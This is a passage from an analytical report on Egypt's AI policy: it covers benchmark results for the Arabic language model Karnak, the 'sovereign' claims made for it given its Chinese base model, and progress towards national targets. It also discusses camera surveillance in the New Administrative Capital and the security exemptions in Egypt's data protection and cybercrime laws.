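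The claim for the smaller class was fair in early 2026. Abbas and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter Karnak on the tests from the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking, and it averaged 77.44. Falcon's 34-billion model reached about 75. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling* (Singh, Garikipati and colleagues, 2026) lists the leaderboard's top entry, a 72-billion model, at 75.86. Singh and colleagues' own model scored 80.18, but they adapted it from DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger than Karnak.

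The Qatari team had no reason to flatter a competitor, which makes its good scores for Karnak more convincing. Its other results were mixed.

| Test by Abbas and colleagues | Karnak | Best other model | Karnak's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exams, standard Arabic | 81.23 | Jais 2, 79.02 | 1st of 10 |
| General knowledge, Egyptian dialect | 72.40 | Jais 2, 72.29 | 1st of 10 |
| General Arab culture | 75.10 | Jais 2, 75.70 | 2nd of 10 |
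| Arabic grammar | 46.08 | Jais 2, 53.12 | 4th of 10 |
| Everyday physical sense, Egyptian dialect | 61.64 | Fanar, 68.12 | 10th of 10 |
| Overall safety | 68.71 | Llama 3.3, 73.97 | 9th of 9 |

Karnak does well on school subjects, even in Egyptian dialect. It does badly on two-option practical questions about ordinary objects, where guessing would score 50%. It also came last on the English version, so dialect doesn't fully explain the result. Karnak's last place on safety is a concern, even though the scores are close together, because the ministry has built the model into a tutor for high-school students.

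The evidence for the larger class comes from QIMMA, a leaderboard described in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues built it in Abu Dhabi after removing faulty questions from existing tests. In the April results, published in Hugging Face's *QIMMA قِمّة*, Karnak came second of 46 models with an average of 66.20, behind Alibaba's far larger Qwen3.5 (68.06) and ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 (65.81). AlQadi and colleagues list the Karnak they tested at 72 billion parameters, so this rank may not apply to the 41-billion-parameter model that people can download.

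Karnak's lead over Jais 2 depends on two programming tests, in which models write Python code from Arabic instructions. Across the other 12 tests, Jais 2 averages 71.5 and Karnak 69.1. The ministry's claim for the larger class therefore holds only if the programming tests count as measures of Arabic ability.

Relative to its rivals, Karnak did worst on ArabCulture, a QIMMA test of everyday customs in 13 Arab countries, including Egypt. It scored 53.49, against 83.24 for Jais 2 and 77.52 for the centre's own AIC-1. This is poor for a national model, and the centre should find out whether the retraining or the scoring method caused it. The legal tests cover Saudi and Moroccan law, so they are not much help in judging the ministry's new legal assistant, which is supposed to guide citizens and small businesses through Egyptian regulations.

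Whether or not the claim was true in February, it is probably out of date now. Jais 3, released in November, includes models with 32 and 36 billion parameters, and its developers report that the family matches or beats the best open models at every size.

### How scoring affects the results

Many Arabic leaderboards score multiple-choice questions by calculating how likely the model is to produce each option and counting the most likely one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. This method is consistent and takes little compute, but it works poorly for some models, especially those that normally reason before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 31.46 on the ArabicMMLU school exams in the leaderboard results that Singh and colleagues reproduce. The same model scored 73.08 on the same exams in tests by Abbas and colleagues, who put three worked examples before each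 question.

Such differences make it hard to say how much the Egyptian team improved the Chinese original. On QIMMA, Karnak's base model averaged 41.11, about 25 points less than Karnak. Some of that gap could come from the scoring method, and the 72-billion-parameter Karnak may have had a different base. AIC-1 gives a cleaner comparison. It averaged 65.37, against 63.26 for the Qwen2.5 model it was built on, so the centre's work added a modest gain of about two points. AIC-1 also held the top score for Arabic grammar on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard.

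Some of the questions contain mistakes. AlQadi and colleagues removed 436 of the 14,163 school-exam questions. The Jais team removed 5.3% of the items in its 15 test sets, including one whose answer key gives the number of NATO members as 15 instead of 32, so a model with up-to-date knowledge would lose a point.

### What "sovereign" means with a Chinese base

The ministry says Egyptian teams built Karnak by enhancing global open-source models and retraining them on selected Egyptian and Arab material, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM*. The ministry argues that Karnak supports digital sovereignty because it can run in local data centres when needed.

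This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A ministry that runs Karnak on its own servers does not have to send citizens' questions abroad, and Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Egypt has already downloaded. The choice of base model was also technically sensible. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) ranked models for Stanford two months before Karnak's launch, and the best one with downloadable parameters was another Qwen model.

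But Egypt did not choose the data behind the base model and cannot fully check what the model learned from it. If Alibaba stops releasing its models, the centre will have to find another supplier or pay for much more training itself. Abu Dhabi's Jais 3 is also built on an existing base model, but that model comes from the same institute, which publishes its training code, logs, and data or data recipes. Like Egypt, Qatar's team uses the word "sovereign" loosely. It calls Fanar sovereign and free of outside AI providers, although it built the model on Google's Gemma.

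Local control also depends on where the ministry runs the model. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud*, the ministry has discussed connecting Karnak to Microsoft's cloud infrastructure in Egypt. The data might then stay in the country, but an American company would operate the computers.

### Speech, chat and research

The ministry has since opened a free pilot of Karnak Chat, an assistant for standard and Egyptian Arabic, on the web and on Android. Other products announced at the February launch include SIA, a tutor for Arabic and Egyptian history, and BelMasry, a set of language engines for colloquial Arabic. AcQua audits citizens' calls to the government's Digital Egypt call centre. The Charter's right to know about AI does not clearly cover this use.

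The council did not name the test behind its 94.1% figure for the court speech recogniser, so the figure can't be compared with results for other systems. Abbas and colleagues have now released a suitable test, a set of long Arabic recordings that includes more than ten hours of dialect and has labels for features such as overlapping speakers and laughter. Hearings have their own vocabulary, so the centre would also need a court test, but a score on the public recordings would show how the recogniser compares with others.

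The startup TokenAI has also released an open model, Horus, with 4 billion parameters. iAfrica reported that it scored 84% on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, which is remarkably high for such a small model. On Arabic mathematics it scored 33%, against 40% for a Qwen model. Middle East AI News pointed out that a university in Abu Dhabi had published Nile-Chat, a pair of open models for Egyptian Arabic, long before Karnak or Horus.

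Egyptian universities have worked on Arabic for much longer, often on sentiment analysis. In 2012, Amira Shoukry and Ahmed Rafea of the American University in Cairo trained programs to classify Egyptian tweets as positive or negative. A year later, Mohamed Aly and Amir Atiya of Cairo University published a collection of more than 63,000 Arabic book reviews with their star ratings. In 2016, Samhaa El-Beltagy of Nile University published a list of Egyptian and standard Arabic expressions marked by sentiment. Given this research, processing public opinion, the use AFTE worries about, would not require a technical breakthrough.

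### Progress against the national targets

Adapting Alibaba's model was partly a way around the shortages of funding, computing power and skilled people that the OECD identified in its 2024 review. The Qatari team had 256 high-end GPUs for Fanar, a smaller model than Karnak, while the state computer listed in Egypt's second strategy has 68. Karnak shows that the centre can produce a competitive model despite these shortages, but Egypt has not necessarily overcome them.

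The Global AI Index, in which Egypt wants to reach 20th place, combines talent, infrastructure, research, private investment and government strategy, so a good Arabic model would affect only a small part of Egypt's score. The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranks governments on their readiness to use AI in public services, and gives credit for having a national strategy. Egypt rose from 111th in 2019 to 56th in 2020, but public services cannot have improved that much in a year, and Oxford Insights had also changed its method.

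The clearest progress on the strategy's own targets is the national model, which works. The numerical targets are harder to check. The council's report on the first half of 2026, as covered in the press, gives the number of AI applications, but the strategy's target is for 10% of businesses to use AI. More than 350 AI companies and start-ups attended the ministry's February summit, but it was an international event, so the figure is weak evidence of progress towards the target of 250 AI companies in Egypt.

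The figures for specialists could be even more misleading. Microsoft has agreed to train 100,000 young professionals and government staff in AI, more than three times the 30,000 specialists that Egypt wants by 2030. If the council counted everyone who finished a short course, it could declare the target met even if none of them could build a model like Karnak.

There is even less evidence of use. Karnak's download page showed 2,923 downloads in one month in spring 2026. Some were probably by developers who tried the model once, while a single download by a government department could serve thousands of people. The ministry must already know how many people return to Karnak Chat after the first week, and it could publish that number.

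Measuring benefit takes more work, but SIA offers a good opportunity. If the tutor reaches schools in stages, the ministry could choose the first schools by lottery and compare their exam results with those of schools still waiting. For the court recogniser, it could compare the time clerks spend correcting the minutes with the time they take to type them from scratch.

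## Surveillance in the New Administrative Capital and the laws on data and cybercrime

Egypt's government has been moving to the New Administrative Capital, a planned city about 45 km east of Cairo. Outsiders cannot test the city's cameras as they can Karnak, and most public knowledge of the monitoring comes from company press releases, brief contract notices and a few news reports. The military and the government own the city's developer, a company called the Administrative Capital for Urban Development (ACUD).

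### Who supplied what

The American company Honeywell has the main surveillance contract. The business news site Enterprise reported a $31 million award for cameras, control systems and other devices, due to be working by early 2020. Honeywell's February 2019 release, carried by Zawya as *Honeywell to deploy world-class public safety and security infrastructure*, described a single control centre that would take in video from more than 6,000 cameras and coordinate police, security units and ambulances. Software would monitor crowds and traffic, detect theft, "observe suspicious people or objects" and raise alarms. Honeywell named a partner, MTI, but not the maker of the cameras.

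None of these functions requires face recognition. Software can count a crowd or spot an abandoned bag without identifying anyone. Face recognition goes further by turning a face into a set of measurements and searching for a close match among stored faces. Honeywell did not explain whether "suspicious people" meant people on a watch list or anyone who stands outside a bank for too long.

The cameras appear to have been installed. In September 2021, a Reuters report in Arab News, *Egypt plans high-tech leap with state-of-the-art new capital* (2021), still described the network in the future tense. By January 2023, Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital* reported that more than 6,000 cameras were monitoring the first residents and that the buildings opened with keycards. It also noted that Honeywell had issued no updates on the project since 2019.

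Other companies helped supply the systems around the cameras. Enterprise's *Honeywell, Etisalat to develop city management system for Egypt’s new capital* (2020) describes a second Honeywell contract for a city operations centre, shared with the phone company Etisalat Misr. Orange Egypt won the $135 million contract for the data centre and cloud platforms, according to Daily News Egypt's *ACUD selects Orange to create $135m data centre, cloud-based platforms*. Capacity Media's *Orange Business Services inks data centre deal for Egypt's "new capital* reports that Orange was to run the centre for five years, with services including video surveillance. It is unclear whether this covers Honeywell's recordings. Nokia supplied software through Orange for ordering and paying for utilities (Nokia, 2023).

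The latest addition is automated traffic enforcement. The traffic expert Ahmed Hisham said in Egypt Independent's *Automated traffic enforcement to arrive on Cairo’s streets soon* (2026) that the system coming to Cairo already operates in the new capital.

| System in the new capital | Supplier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras and security control centre | Honeywell, with MTI | Cameras reported in use by January 2023; use of the analytics unconfirmed |
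| City operations centre | Honeywell and Etisalat Misr | Contract reported in 2020 |
| Data centre and cloud | Orange | Contract signed; role in storing street video unclear |
| Utility ordering and payment | Nokia, through Orange | Due in early 2023 |
| Building keycards | Not named | Reported in use by January 2023 |
| Automated traffic enforcement | Not named | In use by October 2026, according to one expert |
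| Face recognition | None named | Unconfirmed |

The two centres fit a design that Fadel Digham of Egypt's telecommunications regulator presented at the time in *Smart Cities Architecture for Egypt* (Digham, 2019). In that design, a control centre keeps security-sensitive data on a private platform, while a separate operations centre deals with residents and can use open data. The separation is sensible, since a clerk handling a water bill does not need street video. But Honeywell has contracts for both centres, and ACUD has not explained what data can pass between them. Residents also pay bills, use public services and file complaints through a single app, so a link between the centres could reveal a lot about one person.

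### Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

Reuters listed Huawei among the new capital's technology partners in 2021, without giving its role. It attributed the surveillance system to Honeywell.

The best evidence of Huawei video technology concerns the national emergency network, which links police, ambulances and ministries. The journalist Hossam el-Hamalawy and the pseudonymous investigator M_Osint studied official footage of the network's 2022 opening. They report in *Inside the Surveillance Apparatus* (2026) that the control centre used Huawei's HoloSens video platform, and Huawei was reportedly the only company represented at the ceremony.

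The location of the emergency network's main control centre is uncertain. The Egyptian Presidency's *The Unified National Network for Emergency Services and Public Safety* (2022) puts it in the new capital, while Ahram Online's *Unified emergency network to fully secure data, communications* (2022) reports that El-Sisi opened it in Mokattam, a district of Cairo. There may be two centres. The network also handles video elsewhere. The governor of Gharbia told the state news agency MENA that the provincial centre monitors surveillance cameras.

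The Interior Ministry has a newer operations centre. Coordinates given by el-Hamalawy and M_Osint place it in eastern Cairo, well outside the new capital. In 2025 the ministry released a promotional film, *Hidden World*, in which AI analyses video from thousands of cameras across Egypt and face recognition helps to solve a case linked to the dark web. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint call the film the ministry's first official acknowledgement that it uses face recognition. They infer from the emergency network that Huawei probably supplied the operations centre too, but the ministry has not named a supplier.

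A second Chinese company, Yitu, appears only in 2019 footage of the defence minister watching what was reportedly its face-recognition system at a military institute. Nobody has confirmed that Egypt bought the system.

A March 2026 report by Britain's Institute of Development Studies suggests a larger Chinese role. According to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*, the report found that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries surveyed, including Egypt. *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans’ Freedoms* (2026), in the US military's Africa Command magazine ADF, gives the report's figure for Egypt as 6,000 smart cameras. Honeywell's network is almost exactly that size, so the researchers may have included an American company's project in a study of Chinese technology. Honeywell could also have installed Chinese-made cameras, which would make both accounts true.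 *China’s Smart Cities in Africa*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists nine countries with Chinese-backed surveillance systems of this kind, not including Egypt.

Huawei's commercial presence in Egypt is much better documented. Masaar's *The Impact of Chinese Technologies on Human Rights* traces it to a $3 million regional training centre that Huawei opened in Cairo in 2005. In 2017 the company added an OpenLab, where it develops products with business customers in areas including public safety and smart cities. It opened a public cloud region in Cairo in 2024 and presented an AI security system for campuses at its network summit there in April 2026 (Huawei, 2026).

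*How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (El Kadi, 2022) draws on interviews with Huawei staff, customers, students and officials in Egypt and Algeria. Huawei adapted to what each government wanted, including training and local research, so El Kadi rejects the idea that China imposes a ready-made model. But the company kept its technological lead, and neither country gained much ability to make such technology itself. Huawei's cloud and network equipment would be harder to replace than Karnak's Chinese base model, which Egypt already has a copy of.

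### The arguments over the cameras

Officials say the cameras will reduce crime and traffic violations, and that sensors will find leaks and faults in the utilities. They say Egyptian law and international standards will protect the data. Ahmed Ibrahim, a software engineer who bought a flat in the city, told Context that the systems would make life easier and that he trusted the government.

According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the Institute of Development Studies found "no compelling evidence" that such surveillance reduces overall crime or terrorism. That finding does not cover road safety. Automated fines might well slow drivers down, and the government could check by publishing accident figures from before and after the fines were introduced.

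Honeywell's contract comes to roughly $5,000 per camera, including control systems, while the Nigerian figures that ADF reports come to $47,000. The two projects probably cover different things, but the American option doesn't look expensive, even though low prices are a common argument for Chinese technology and El Kadi confirms that Chinese firms price digital infrastructure competitively.

Critics worry most about how the police could use the system. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now told Context that cameras across the city give the authorities an unparalleled ability to crack down on protesters. The state does track its critics by other means. In *Digital Surveillance in Africa*, Abrougui describes repeated attempts in 2023 to put Predator spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former MP who had announced a run for president. Since 2019, a unit of the Public Prosecution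 has also monitored social media and filed cases against users.

The evidence for political use of the cameras is weaker. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint, who are critical of the Interior Ministry, found no conclusive public evidence that Egypt has used face recognition directly for political repression. The Institute of Development Studies reports that African governments often use these systems against opponents, but the published summaries give no Egyptian case. Abrougui's argument does not depend on one, because people who believe they are being watched may stay away from a protest even if nobody is monitoring the cameras.

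The complaint about oversight is easier to confirm. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation reports that a national committee has coordinated camera surveillance since 2015 under an assistant interior minister, so the committee is part of the police system it would have to oversee. *The Smart, the Artificial and the Authoritarian*, a 2026 journal article based on policy and legal documents, calls the new capital an "authoritarian smart city", built more for the regime's security than for residents. Those documents are good evidence of who controls the system, but not of how officers use it each day.

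### The data protection law and its exemptions

The Charter tells people who build AI to obey existing law. While the AI law remains a draft, the most relevant law is the Personal Data Protection Law, No. 151 of 2020. An organisation may process personal data only with the person's explicit consent or another legal ground, such as a contract or a legal duty. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, use it for the stated purpose and delete it when that purpose ends, according to Chambers. So an employer who collects photographs for building passes cannot simply reuse them to train a face-recognition model.

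Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes biometric and health data, political opinions, religious beliefs and all data about children. An organisation normally needs written consent and a licence to process this data. It generally also needs a licence or permit to send personal data abroad, and the receiving country must protect the data at least as well as Egypt does.

The regulator is the Personal Data Protection Centre. The communications minister chairs both its board and the AI council. The Centre's board also includes representatives of the Defence and Interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, which is an anti-corruption agency.

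The law took effect in October 2020, and its executive regulations were due six months later. The ministry issued them in November 2025. Organisations then had one year to comply, so the full regime has applied only since November 2026. It is too early to judge how strictly the regulator will enforce it.

The exemptions are the most important part of the law for state cameras. The law does not apply to personal data held by "national security bodies", which it defines as the Presidency and the same four institutions that sit on the regulator's board. The exemption applies whatever the purpose of the data, so it would cover an Interior Ministry list of people who attended a lawful meeting as well as a list of murder suspects.

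ACUD is not one of the five exempt security bodies, so if its control centre stores the street video, the law arguably applies to ACUD until the police take a copy. But the security bodies can extend their exemption to other data for unspecified "considerations", which may cover the whole centre. The law also separately exempts data in police reports, investigations and lawsuits, and data processed to carry out a legal provision. This last exemption might cover automated traffic fines.

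The officials' assurance that Egyptian law will protect the data is therefore much weaker than it sounds. The constitution protects private life, including from the police, but it sets no time limit for keeping recordings and gives the data regulator no power to inspect police databases.

### The cybercrime law

The other main law, No. 175 of 2018, deals with what people do online. Internet and phone companies must keep records of their users' activity for 180 days and give the security bodies technical help on request. Prosecutors can order a website blocked if its content is criminal and threatens national security or the economy, and a court then reviews the order. In urgent cases the police can go directly to the telecommunications regulator to have a site blocked. The authorities were already blocking sites on a large scale in 2017, so the law partly formalized an existing practice.

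The law also makes it a crime to violate the "family values" of Egyptian society, which it does not define. The penalty is at least six months in prison, a fine or both. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) counted prosecutions of at least 29 online creators in July and August 2025 and 21 more in October, on charges that included undermining family values. Most of those targeted in the summer were women. Political speech carries similar risks. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) lists false news, insults to institutions and abuse of public morals among the charges the authorities can use against critics.

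Another provision can apply to AI-made images, although parliament passed it before image generators were common. Anyone who deliberately uses software to link another person's data to indecent content, or to present it in a way that harms their honour, faces two to five years in prison, a fine or both. This would clearly cover a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate. A minister might also invoke it against a satirist, because harm to honour is a broad test. The provision punishes the person who misuses the software but sets no duties for the company that built it. The council's guidelines on generative AI address deepfakes more directly, but they are not binding.

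### One face, two cameras

Suppose a woman named Mona walks down a street in the new capital and into a pharmacy. A street camera films her outside, and the pharmacy's camera films her at the counter. Abrougui reports that parliament approved a bill in 2018 requiring shops and restaurants to install cameras.

| Question | Street camera | Pharmacy camera |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the recording? | ACUD, the police or both | The pharmacy |
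| Does the data law apply? | Arguably to ACUD; not to the police | Yes |
| Does filming need Mona's consent? | Not if the police hold the data; ACUD would need some legal ground | Probably not, if the law requires the camera |
| What if software identifies her face? | The police need no licence under the data law | The pharmacy normally needs a licence and her written consent |
| Can it go to a foreign cloud? | The data law does not stop the police | Only under the rules on transfers |
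| Where can she complain? | Not to the data regulator about the police | To the data regulator |

Suppose someone steals from the pharmacy and the police ask for the recording. The pharmacy's copy stays under the data law, so Mona can ask to see it and complain if the owner posts it online, but the police copy is exempt. If the police run it through face recognition and wrongly match Mona to the thief, the data law gives her no right to see the match or have it deleted. She would have to contest it in the criminal case, if the prosecutor disclosed it.

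Her phone could reveal her identity even if the software failed. If she used the Wi-Fi from a lamppost, the provider would keep a record of the connection for 180 days. Egypt requires people to register SIM cards with an identity card, so the phone company could help connect the device to her name.

ACUD could answer some of the open questions by publishing its contract with Honeywell, which should list the software it bought. Finding out how officers use that software would require an audit of their searches, including whose faces they looked for and why, which a court could order. Context cites Kenya, where in 2020 the High Court demanded stronger rules for a digital identity scheme and barred the government from using it to collect DNA and location data. Without such an audit or ruling in Egypt, defence lawyers may never learn whether a camera or an informer identified their client.
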